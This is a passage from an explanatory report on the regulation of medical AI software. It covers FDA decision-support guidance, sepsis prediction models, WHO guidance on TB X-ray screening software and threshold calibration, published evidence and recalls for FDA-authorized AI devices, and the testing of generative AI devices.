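| One recommendation instead of a list | A device | No enforcement if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met |
| Type of patient information | What clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | Can include other information if accepted sources support its relevance |
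| Repeated measurements | Somewhere between a single sample and a continuous one | Occasional readings, such as routine vital signs, generally do not form a "pattern" |
| Explanation of the method | A detailed account of inputs and algorithm | A more general summary suited to the user |
| Urgent decisions | Count mainly against the third condition | Count mainly against the fourth |

The FDA calls its decision not to enforce the rules "enforcement discretion." The software legally remains a device, and the agency can reverse the decision. Gonzalez and Newberger find it odd that the FDA didn't read the third condition more broadly instead, though either approach has the same immediate effect for developers.

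### How a few words change the answer

One of the FDA's new examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test for heart strain, for a health care professional to consider. The FDA will not enforce device rules for this software. The software does need review if it also uses genetic variants with no established relevance, or if it predicts an event "in the next 24 hours."

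The time limit makes sense because of the fourth condition. A doctor planning next year's treatment can check the blood pressure and smoking history and disagree with the software, but one who may have minutes to act is more likely to accept its answer, a tendency known as automation bias. The FDA doesn't specify a cutoff between 24 hours and the distant future.

The exemption covers only recommendations to professionals, so the same heart-risk calculation in a phone app for the public would not qualify. The FDA says its existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

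ImmunoScore predicts sepsis within 24 hours, so by analogy with the heart example it would still need review under the 2026 text. So would a sepsis alert that a nurse must act on immediately. It is unclear whether the Epic model would need review if a hospital used it to draw up a daily list of patients for a nurse to check. The model would make the same errors, but the decision would be less urgent and the nurse would have time to look at the record. However, the software would still be predicting an emergency.

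The wording has also had less effect in practice than the guidance implies. The 2022 guidance treated any sepsis risk score as a device, but when the FDA authorized ImmunoScore, MedTech Dive reported that hospitals were already using early-detection tools the agency had not reviewed.

### The dispute over the boundary

Critics of the 2022 guidance argued that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote and that these discouraged useful software. They included the current chairman of the Senate health committee, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). Their argument has some merit, because the third condition explicitly allows recommendations, and a risk score can be less directive than a recommendation.

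The FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment. Its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation." Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the agency had been too cautious about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores may endanger patients if they are not properly validated.

The first Epic model supports that warning. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when the Michigan study found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. An FDA review might have exposed the problem earlier, particularly if the agency had asked for tests at outside hospitals, as it did with ImmunoScore. But Epic produced a much better version without FDA review, after independent researchers published criticisms of the first. Such corrections depend on hospitals having the staff and data to run these studies and being willing to publish bad results.

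In 2026, Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, proposed that Congress create a specific framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves, instead of regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, summarizes the proposal. Three experts whom RAPS interviewed supported it.

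The case for treating hospital-built models separately is that a hospital can test its model on the patients it will serve, which a company selling nationwide can't do. The hospital can also retrain the model when its patients change. But a hospital that builds a model has a stake in its success, as a company does, and academic expertise doesn't make sepsis easy to predict. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the Epic model did worst at the two academic referral centers, where patients have more complex illnesses.

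Congress would also have to decide what counts as a hospital's own model. Epic chooses the design and inputs of the second version of its model, and each hospital then trains it on local records. If local training makes it the hospital's own model, rules written for in-house research could cover a commercial product used in hundreds of hospitals. If it doesn't, two hospitals could run very similar models on similar patients under different rules, depending on who wrote the code.

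## Software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis (TB) is a bacterial disease that usually attacks the lungs. Though curable, it still kills more people than any other disease caused by a single infectious agent, according to *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, a 2026 study from Manila. Many people with TB never get a diagnosis. A chest X-ray can identify people who need a test for the bacteria, but many places with a lot of TB have too few people trained to read the X-rays.

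Several companies sell software that reads chest X-rays in place of a human reader and scores each image for signs of TB. People whose images score above a threshold go on to a confirmatory test, usually of sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs). Makers normally define the intended use of their own products, but the WHO has defined the use for this software, and companies that want its endorsement have to fit their products to that definition.

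### The 2021 recommendation and its limits

WHO (2021) recommended that TB programs may use software "in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays for both screening and triage. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO (2025) kept the same wording in a guideline on TB and other illnesses.

WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* sets out the limits.

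| | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 15 and older | Younger children |
| Disease | TB in the lungs, confirmed by finding the bacteria | Possibly TB only outside the lungs, or TB diagnosed without finding the bacteria |
| Image | Digital X-rays taken from the front or back | Side and oblique views; the WHO did not know whether the software works on film |
| Product | Software that does no worse in external validation than the products the WHO reviewed | Software without such a test |

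The software replaces only the person who reads the X-ray. A radiographer still has to take a usable image, and a positive result justifies testing for TB but not treating it. A radiologist looking for TB may also notice a tumor that the software might miss, and the WHO's experts had no data on whether the software could tell TB from other lung diseases.

### Screening and triage

In screening, health workers X-ray people whether or not they have symptoms, for instance everyone in a crowded district. In triage, they use the X-ray to sort people who have come to a clinic, often because of a cough or fever. The WHO assessed the two uses separately for three reasons.

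Screening tends to find earlier disease, so a threshold that works in a clinic may miss more cases in screening. Prevalence is also lower in screening, typically below 5%, compared with 10% to 20% in triage. The duty to the patient differs too, because when someone comes to a clinic with a cough and gets a negative result, staff should still look for another cause.

A study's title doesn't always show which use the study tested. Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, used 1,890 X-rays from a program that searched for undiagnosed cases. But 91.5% of the people reported at least one symptom and 15.3% had TB, figures typical of triage. A manufacturer would need other data to support using its software to screen people who feel well.

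### The evidence behind the recommendation

The WHO's experts considered three independent evaluations of three products: CAD4TB version 6, Lunit INSIGHT CXR and qXR version 2. The experts did not know which results belonged to which brand. Each product's threshold was the score at which it detected 90% of the people with confirmed TB. The experts compared the product's specificity at that threshold with the specificity of human readers in the same studies.

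The experts saw ranges of results because differences in method made pooling impossible. WHO (2024), a draft specification for makers of this software, gives the figures for these ranges.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, software | 90% to 92% | 23% to 66% |
| Screening, human readers | 82% to 93% | 14% to 63% |
| Triage, software | 90% to 91% | 25% to 79% |
| Triage, human readers | 89% to 96% | 36% to 63% |

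The software's sensitivity is close to 90% everywhere because the evaluators chose the thresholds afterward to produce that figure. A screening program has to set its threshold before it knows who has TB. In the draft, the WHO acknowledges that it is unclear what sensitivity the software would have with a threshold chosen in advance, and its calculations use a range of 60% to 90%.

Specificity is the more informative result, and it varied greatly between sites. Because the ranges for software and human readers overlapped, the WHO concluded that the two differ little. The overlap is weak evidence for this, because the ranges could overlap even if software did worse than the readers at every site, as long as the sites differed enough from one another.

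The WHO's better argument is that in many clinics, general practitioners with no training in radiology read the X-rays, and they may be less accurate than the readers in the studies. Where nobody can read X-rays, the software only has to be better than having no X-ray.

### Comparing products on the same patients

Studies of single products are hard to compare because each study has different patients. Qin and colleagues avoided this problem by running five products on the same X-rays (*Tuberculosis detection from chest x-rays for triaging in a high tuberculosis-burden setting*, Lancet Digital Health, 2021). The X-rays came from almost 24,000 people aged 15 or older who attended three TB centers in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The reference standard was Xpert, a rapid test for the bacteria's DNA.

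The five products had AUCs from 0.85 to 0.91, and all did better than the radiologists who had read the same images. At 90% sensitivity, only qXR (74% specificity) and CAD4TB (73%) reached the 70% minimum specificity that the WHO then set for a triage test. Any of the five could have halved the number of Xpert tests and still found more than 90% of the cases. These results apply to triage, though, because the people screened had come or been referred to a TB center.

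The study also showed that scores from different products are not interchangeable. *Artificial intelligence*, a paper on TB screening in Romania, summarizes a five-product comparison in which JF CXR-1 kept a sensitivity above 90% at most thresholds. Sensitivity for CAD4TB, Lunit and qXR stayed at about 80% over most of the scale but dropped quickly at thresholds above 0.8. A program that switched products and kept its old threshold could therefore unintentionally miss many more cases or send many more people for testing.

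The Stop TB Partnership, which supports national TB programs, summarizes a comparison closer to screening. Investigators ran 11 products on X-rays of 774 participants in a South African TB prevalence survey, and many of the products had high AUCs. Because the investigators selected people with and without TB separately (a case-control design), the study's predictive values don't apply to a screening program.

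By 2024 the WHO's evidence was out of date because all three products it had reviewed had new versions and many competitors had appeared. The WHO invited makers to submit their software, and FIND, a nonprofit in Geneva that evaluates diagnostic tests, assessed the products independently. Six met the WHO's standards for people aged 15 and older, according to a June 2025 announcement that the European AIDS Treatment Group (EATG) reposted as *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). The full statement, WHO's *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), reports separate results for community screening and health facilities.

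An approval of this kind can also go out of date, since companies regularly release new versions and say they are better. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) tested successive versions of one approved brand on the same X-rays from Ho Chi Minh City. Nobody had done this independently before, although four years had passed since the WHO's recommendation.

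*PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis* (2026) compared CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit scores on chest X-rays from 250 people with the same people's PT–CT scans, which are much more detailed and show both the structure of the lungs and areas of active inflammation. On average, all three products gave higher scores to people whose PET–CT scans suggested TB than to people with normal lungs or other abnormalities. This supports using the software to find disease before symptoms appear, but it doesn't show how many cases a given score threshold would catch.

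The same study shows a weakness in the usual reference standard. Four people had TB that was missed on the first attempt at testing, either because Xpert was negative or because they could not cough up a sample. Investigators confirmed the disease only after helping them produce sputum and culturing it. A study that relied on the first attempt would have counted the software's high score for some of these people as a false positive.

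### How many tests it takes to find a case

Suppose a program takes chest X-rays of 10,000 people, reads them with software that has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and sends everyone with a positive result for a confirmatory test. For the table, suppose also that the confirmatory test is always correct.

| | Screening, 1% have TB | Triage, 15% have TB |
|---|---|---|
| People with TB | 100 | 1,500 |
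| Cases found | 90 | 1,350 |
| Cases missed | 10 | 150 |
| False positives | 2,970 | 2,550 |
| Confirmatory tests | 3,060 | 3,900 |
| Tests per case found | 34 | 2.9 |

In general,

tests per case found = 1 + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence).

Software that is affordable in a clinic may therefore be unaffordable in a village, even if it is equally accurate in both, which it probably won't be. The example's 70% specificity is higher than any figure in the WHO's screening evidence, which ranges from 23% to 66%. The program would need 38 tests per case at 66% specificity and 86 at 23%, compared with 100 if all 10,000 people were tested without an X-ray.

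False alarms can also lead to wrong diagnoses. If the confirmatory test were wrongly positive in 1% of people without TB, the screening program would diagnose TB in about 30 people who did not have it and 90 who did. In triage, about 26 of nearly 1,400 diagnoses would be wrong.

### Choosing a threshold locally

TB software usually lets each screening program set the threshold, partly because the same threshold can give different sensitivity and specificity in different populations, and partly because programs differ in how many confirmatory tests they can afford. The first Epic sepsis model also left the threshold to hospitals, whereas the company behind the retinal software IDx-DR fixed one threshold for every clinic.

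Suppose a higher threshold gave the program in the example 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity. In screening, it would find 80 cases with 1,565 tests instead of 90 cases with 3,060. The lower threshold therefore needs about 150 more tests for each of the ten extra cases, compared with an average of 34 tests per case across all 90. In triage, the lower threshold finds 150 more cases with 1,425 more tests, or fewer than ten per extra case, which is much easier to justify.

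If confirmatory tests are scarce, a screening program may find more TB with the higher threshold. With 3,060 tests, it could X-ray about 19,600 people and find 156 cases instead of 90. But it would need twice as many X-rays, and each screened person with TB would be more likely to go undiagnosed. In its 2024 draft, the WHO suggests that screening programs might do better to match human readers' specificity than their sensitivity, because the burden of false positives often keeps poorer countries from using the software.

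To choose well, a program needs to know how the software performs on its own patients. The 2021 WHO guideline has a section on initial calibration, and a toolkit from the same year, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, is meant to help programs carry it out. In outline, a calibration study works like this:

1. The program decides whether the software is for screening or triage, and enrolls people who resemble those it will serve. It uses the X-ray machines and the software version it plans to use later.
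2. Staff X-ray everyone and record the raw score without acting on any threshold.
3. Everyone has a confirmatory test, whatever the score. Otherwise nobody would know how many cases the software missed.
4. Analysts calculate sensitivity, specificity and the number of confirmatory tests at every possible threshold.
5. The program picks the threshold whose missed cases and testing costs it can accept, and checks it again if the software, the machines or the patients change.

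Step 3 is the most expensive because it requires testing many people to find enough with TB. If a study includes 100 people with TB and 90 score above the chosen threshold, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 82.6% to 94.5%. Finding those 100 people takes about 670 tests in triage at 15% prevalence, but about 10,000 in screening at 1% prevalence.

Investigators can save money by testing everyone who scores above a low threshold and only a random tenth of the rest. Each TB case found in that tenth then counts as ten, so a single case can noticeably change the estimated sensitivity. For example, if 90 people with TB score above the threshold, estimated sensitivity is 90% if the sample of low scorers contains one case and 82% if it contains two.

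A TB screening program that can't afford a study in advance can start with a provisional threshold and adjust it as test results come in. The Stop TB Partnership's *Implementation Guide of Computer Aided Detection (CAD) Technology with Ultraportable X-ray Devices* includes a method for doing this. The program has to test some people who score below the threshold, because results from people above it can show that the threshold is too low but not that it is too high.

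### Children, people with HIV and people with past tuberculosis

The WHO still did not recommend the software for children under 15 when it approved the six products in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, explains that children with TB frequently have swollen lymph nodes inside the chest or faint, nonspecific changes, which are harder to see than the cavities common in adults' lungs. Software trained on adult X-rays may have had few examples of these signs. The software is also harder to test in young children because they often can't cough up sputum, so fewer of them have a confirmed diagnosis to check its results against.

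The recommendation covers adults with HIV and adults who have had TB, but the software tends to be less accurate in both groups. In the South African comparison of products, performance was generally worst in these two groups and in older participants. Scott et al. (2025), who evaluated the software in community screening, point out that chest X-rays in general have low specificity where HIV and past TB are common.

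HIV weakens the immune response that produces many of the typical signs of TB, so the X-ray of someone with both HIV and TB may look almost normal, and the software may miss the disease. Past TB leaves scars that can look like active disease, which leads to false alarms. In the PET–CT study, people whose scans suggested inactive TB had higher scores than people with normal lungs or unrelated abnormalities.

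These groups can be large. In the Zambian study, 37.2% of participants had HIV and 23.8% had a history of TB. If a quarter of the people without active TB in a district had a history of it, and specificity were 40% for them and 75% for everyone else, that quarter would account for 44% of false positives.

A higher threshold for people with past TB would reduce that number, but the program would then miss more cases in a group that is more likely than others to get TB. A calibration study could settle whether to use a higher threshold only if it included enough people with past TB.

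### What prequalification adds

On September 25, 2026, WHO (2026) announced that it was expanding prequalification, its quality assessment for international purchasing, to include contraceptives and TB screening technologies. Europa Press' *La OMS amplía su programa de precalificación de dispositivos médicos con anticonceptivos* (2026) reports that the expansion includes AI programs that read digital chest X-rays.

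WHO is currently piloting its prequalification assessment of this software. According to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*, a product is eligible only if its manufacturer intends it to replace human readers of digital X-rays in screening and triage, and if the WHO department responsible for TB has already endorsed it. The 2025 approval of six products was such an endorsement. Prequalification adds a review of the manufacturer, including its quality system, labeling, cybersecurity and complaint handling.

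The 2024 draft specification is the most detailed account of the evidence the WHO wants, although the pilot's requirements may differ from it. Under the draft, a maker should:

- test the software on data that played no part in training it, separately for screening and for triage
- compare it with at least three radiologists reading the same people's X-rays, and score both against tests for the bacteria and against a clinical diagnosis
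- include patients from at least two of the WHO's world regions, with enough people in important groups, such as those with HIV or past TB, to estimate performance in each
- report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold it recommends, and say whether it recommends others for particular groups or countries
- consider at least one study in a low- or middle-income country with the people who will actually use the software.

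Agreement with another reader or another program is not enough. Software that only assists a radiologist is outside the scheme. In the draft, the WHO also sees no need for the multi-reader, multi-case design that ScreenPoint used for its mammography software. It says such studies usually make sense only where patient images are hard to obtain, and typically can't include a wide range of patients.

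The software may pass even if it is somewhat less accurate than the radiologists. The WHO's calculations use non-inferiority margins of 10 or 20 percentage points. With a 10-point margin, if radiologists find 90% of cases, the maker has to rule out a sensitivity below 80% for the software.

The WHO's recommended sample sizes are not quite consistent across study designs. It prefers studies that enroll people as they come, and recommends more than 15,350 participants for screening, assuming 2% have TB, and more than 3,100 for triage, assuming 10% do. Either study would include only about 310 people with TB, but the WHO recommends at least 760 with the disease for studies that select people with and without TB separately.

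The numbers differ because they rest on different assumptions. The first two match a calculation that assumes the software is one percentage point less sensitive than radiologists. The 760 matches one that assumes it is five points less sensitive, which the WHO considers more realistic. Under the five-point assumption, the screening study would need 41,900 people. A study that is too small is mainly a risk to the software's makers, because it is more likely to fail acceptable software than to pass bad software.

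The sample sizes are also for one population as a whole. If a group of special concern made up 10% of participants and had TB as often as everyone else, a screening study would need more than 150,000 people for that group alone to reach the same size. Makers can instead recruit extra people from the group, but under the draft they must work out how many themselves.

Makers do not have to show that using the software leads to more diagnoses or fewer deaths. The WHO treats that as a separate question for health ministries and its own guidelines, although its general advice on medical AI mentions a randomized trial as an option before a large national purchase. The lack of this evidence matters less for TB than it might for other diseases, because effective treatment exists and a TB program can count the cases it finds. The program still has to find out how many people with a positive X-ray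 go on to have the confirmatory test.

The maker's evidence applies to the threshold the maker chose. A health ministry that calibrates the software locally will probably choose a different threshold, and the sensitivity will then differ from the figure that supported prequalification. In the draft, the WHO asks makers to describe how they selected the threshold and to address calibration in their usability studies, but only the ministry can measure the sensitivity at its own threshold.

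## What has been published about authorized AI devices

Independent researchers have studied most of the products described so far. Most authorized AI devices get much less attention, and for many of them the only public account of the evidence is the summary the FDA posts with its decision. Several teams have read large numbers of these summaries to find out how makers generally test AI devices.

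### Counting the devices

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its September 4, 2026 update, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that there were fewer than 100 in 2018.

The FDA's list of authorized AI devices is incomplete. According to the page that carries it, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries, so it can miss products whose summaries don't use those terms. Each authorization also gets its own entry, so a product such as Transpara can count several times.

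### The search for trials

The largest review, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), found very little evidence on whether patients benefit. It covered the devices on the FDA's list and in an American College of Radiology catalog as of December 5, 2025, and linked 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Twelve had results in the registry, 12 had a peer-reviewed paper, and three (0.2% of all the devices) had a trial whose main outcome was patient-centered, such as death, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life.

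The search had three steps:

1. A program searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the names of devices and makers together with outcome terms such as "mortality" and "readmission."
2. Another program collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages.
3. The reviewers searched PubMed for papers that carried those numbers, and read the registry entries by hand.

This method can miss a trial that the maker didn't mention to the FDA. For example, both searches could miss the MASAI mammography trial, because ScreenPoint didn't need it for clearance and the PubMed terms didn't include its main outcome, interval cancer. The reviewers also classified trials only by their main outcome, so the Houston stroke trial would count as a workflow study, although it recorded deaths and disability. The reviewers could not access some FDA summaries in full and did not search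 systematically for unregistered studies.

The search also couldn't find unpublished evidence. The FDA says its summaries leave out most of the information a maker may submit. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that missing publications don't prove the agency's review was poor, but point out that doctors and patients can't check evidence they can't see. Three is therefore best read as the minimum number of devices with outcome trials, and the other 1,354 may also have been tested.

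Of the 34 trials, 28 had accuracy or another surrogate as the main outcome, and 25 had 500 participants or fewer. The reviewers describe the trials as prospective, but they class four as retrospective in their breakdown. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a trial, compared with 12 of 126 in cardiology. The FDA's preference for reader studies in radiology may explain part of that gap, because these studies use stored images and need not involve a registered trial.

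### Why other reviews found more studies

In 2024, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked for published validation of 521 devices. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that they found none for 226 of them (43%). According to MedTech Dive, they counted a study as prospective if it tested the device in patient care or used data collected after the study began.

Two other studies relied mainly on the FDA's own documents. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices authorized by July 2023. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices listed by August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 of these devices (56%), stated that there was none for 218 (24%), and left it unclear whether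 there was one for 180 (20%).

| Review | Devices | With a prospective study | With a randomized trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues | 521 | 148 (28%) | 22 |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 53 (8%) | 6 |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 53 (6%) | 12 |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | 30 (2%) | Not reported |

The drop from 22 randomized trials to 6 or 12 comes from where each team looked and how much the summaries disclosed. It can't be a real decline, because the later lists contain most of the devices on the earlier ones. Half of the 505 studies that Windecker and colleagues found had no stated design, and some of those may have been prospective.

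The difference is even larger for journal articles. Lin and colleagues searched by device, maker and institution, and found peer-reviewed research on 272 of 691 devices (39%). The 2026 review includes only the 12 papers that could be traced from a trial number.

The reviews' findings on outcomes are much more consistent. Lin and colleagues found patient outcomes reported in only three of the 691 summaries. Even if both teams missed several times as many studies as they found, outcome evidence would still be rare.

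### What the public summaries leave out

Many summaries lack the details a hospital needs to judge whether a device suits its patients. Lin and colleagues found a sample size in 323 of 691 summaries (47%), the number of test sites in 127 (18%) and the demographics of the study population in 31 (4%). Where makers gave the figures, the median study had 300 participants and four sites.

Four sites is one more than the FDA's 2025 draft suggests, but 300 participants is too few to say much about subgroups. Most makers didn't report subgroup results. Windecker and colleagues found information on sex subgroups for 145 (29%) of the 505 devices with a clinical study, and on age subgroups for 117 (23%).

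Reporting has improved somewhat. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, studied all 168 devices authorized in 2024. Participants' sex was reported in 73 summaries (43%) and their race or ethnicity in 26 (15%). Only 49 (29%) gave both sensitivity and specificity, and 28 (17%) included a predetermined change control plan.

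Some of these gaps matter less than they seem. Software that sharpens a scan or measures a heart chamber doesn't produce a positive or negative result, so it may have no sensitivity to report. A figure missing from the summary may still be in the application. The model card in the FDA's draft would make more of this information public, but it is optional.

Even a complete summary would not help a buyer who uses the device outside its cleared indications. Almarie and colleagues cite an earlier review in which the makers of nearly a fifth of AI devices on the US market described capabilities that were not in those indications. The FDA may have reviewed no evidence for those capabilities.

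### Do untested devices have more recalls?

If weak evidence leads to bad products, devices with weak evidence would probably be recalled more often. A recall can mean correcting a device or removing it from the market.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices (6.3%). Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

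Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed up the 903 devices that Windecker's team examined. The raw figures show a similar pattern.

| Group | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
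| Software with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

The last two rows suggest another explanation. A scanner with an AI feature can break in ways that software alone can't. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a faulty locking mechanism and for grease that left marks on head scans, and no study of the AI would have prevented either. If makers of scanners are also less likely to run clinical studies, devices without studies will have more recalls even if the studies make no difference.

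The link became much weaker when Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other characteristics. Devices with no information about a clinical study had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under their model, was 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. For devices that included hardware, the ratio was 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66). Ren and colleagues still present missing evidence as a risk factor because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, medical specialty and year of clearance, but not for hardware, which may partly explain their stronger result.

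Extensive testing before sale doesn't prevent recalls. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports that more than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the past decade had serious recalls. The recalls had no major consistent link to the characteristics of the devices or their studies. Because these devices treat patients directly, their recall rate can't be fairly compared with that of diagnostic software.

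Recalls are also a poor measure of diagnostic errors. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse event reports for 36 of the 691 devices they studied, and 458 of these reports described malfunctions. If a program and the radiologist using it both miss a faint tumor, the radiologist won't notice an error to report.

### Does thin evidence pass from device to device?

Abulibdeh and colleagues blame much of the evidence gap on the 510(k) route. They argue that a maker can compare a new device with a predicate that was poorly tested, and that the new device can then serve as the predicate for another. Suppose the first device has 90% sensitivity, and the FDA accepts each successor if its sensitivity is no more than three percentage points below that of its predicate. The fourth successor could have a sensitivity of 78%.

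Predicate chains can grow quickly. Almarie and colleagues identified the main predicate for 155 of the 159 devices that took the 510(k) route in 2024, and the median predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years. Of the 141 different predicates, 50 (35%) were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. Windecker and colleagues report that FDA rules don't prohibit a maker from using a voluntarily recalled device as a predicate.

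Some predicates are also only distantly related to the new product. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* covers 24 intensive-care devices with 510(k) clearance, three of which had predicates intended for different conditions, body parts and image types.

However, a device with a distant predicate may still have been tested. Transpara's predicate was a wrist-fracture program, but the special controls still required evidence that radiologists did better with Transpara. The criticism applies more strongly to devices without such controls. According to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 12 of the 61 orthopedic AI devices that took the conventional 510(k) route had no reported clinical testing. The same was true of four of the seven that used the special 510(k), a faster process for changes to a maker's own device.

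Even strict special controls don't test the FDA's original judgment that the device type helps patients. With ContaCT, for example, the agency judged that alerting a stroke specialist sooner would lead to better outcomes, and makers of later alert software don't have to test that. If the judgment was wrong, it is wrong for every product of that type. Such an error is more serious than a gradual loss of accuracy because accuracy tests can't reveal it. It may also be cheaper to fix, since one good trial could inform decisions about several products that hospitals use in the same way.

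### When an outcome trial would be reasonable

The FDA holds that evidence should fit the device's use and risk. According to its list page, reviewers consider whether the studies are appropriate for the intended use and technology. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that AI devices, most of them in Class II, follow the same risk-based rules as other devices.

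This is a good answer for many products. If doctors already know how to act on a heart measurement, software that makes the measurement accurately doesn't need a trial with deaths as the outcome. Much the same is true of software for diabetic retinopathy, which doctors know how to treat.

A trial makes more sense when a device could be accurate and still fail to help. Mammography software may find harmless cancers, which is why the MASAI trial measured interval cancers. Sepsis alerts may come after the doctor has already acted.

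Sepsis would be an especially practical place to start because deaths occur within weeks and hospitals can switch on alerts in random order. If 10% of patients with sepsis die, a trial would need about 27,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9%, and more if it randomized whole hospitals. That is a large trial, but hundreds of hospitals already use the Epic model.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want a more general requirement with three stages. Makers would test a device on stored data from diverse patients before clearance, run a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and then run an outcome trial with at least 2,000 people at several centers. The last stage alone would need at least 336,000 participants if it applied to all 168 devices authorized in 2024.

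A single minimum trial size also suits few uses. A trial of 2,000 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to about 6.5%. If the outcome affected only five people in 1,000, a trial would need about 19,000 people to detect even a halving. The reviewers themselves note that a maker may replace the software before a trial ends.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue time-limited clearances, which would lapse unless the maker supplied confirmatory data. Patients could use a promising device while the study went on, and the FDA could reserve these clearances for uses whose benefit is uncertain. The approach would work only if the agency was willing to let a clearance lapse after hospitals had come to depend on the product.

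### Measuring performance in practice

Monitoring devices after they go on sale could fill some of these gaps. On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to do it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) lists the topics, which included performance metrics, data sources, monitoring tools, how people interact with the software, and which changes should trigger a new assessment. The FDA said it was not announcing new expectations, and it accepted comments until December 1.

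As an example of a useful reply, the law firm suggested that a maker of imaging software could describe how it tracks sensitivity, specificity and false positives through hospital records, with automatic alerts when the data change and periodic checks by radiologists. Such a system depends on hospitals, which hold the records and have to consider patients' consent and privacy. It also needs reliable diagnoses for patients with negative results, which is also a difficulty for the monitoring plans in the FDA's draft.

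The Congressional Research Service mentions the request in its June 2026 overview but does not mention any resulting policy. Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after deployment, and to report within 90 days of the passage of the agency's 2026 budget.

In August 2026 the FDA again asked for comments on monitoring, this time in a discussion paper on generative AI. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* reports that the paper describes monitoring in proportion to risk. According to Taylor, the only new draft among the agency's top guidance priorities is also about generative AI. For other AI devices, the next step is therefore likely to be the final version of the 2025 draft.

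The FDA may also review fewer AI devices before they are sold. The Congressional Research Service notes that several types of radiology AI had been candidates for exemption from 510(k) review. Makers of exempt devices would no longer submit test results for the FDA to summarize, and hospitals would depend even more on evidence from actual use.

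## Generative AI and open-ended uses

The devices in the earlier sections perform tasks that their makers chose in advance. IDx-DR checks for diabetic eye disease and ContaCT for a blocked artery. Generative AI models, such as those behind chatbots, produce text, images or other content in response to almost anything a user asks. In a discussion paper dated August 18, 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asks how it should evaluate medical devices built on such models. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

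### Why open-ended software is hard to test

Investigators can test retinal software on a set of photographs, but a chatbot has no comparable set of inputs. Even a form with 20 yes-or-no questions about symptoms has more than a million possible sets of answers, and free-text descriptions allow far more. The FDA accepts that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical," according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

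The output is harder to score, too. A paragraph of advice can name the right disease and still recommend the wrong dose. The same question may get a different answer the next time it is asked. If a chatbot gives safe advice about a case in nine runs out of ten, a test that runs the case once will usually miss the unsafe advice. Repeating every question would reveal the variation, but someone would then have to score all the answers.

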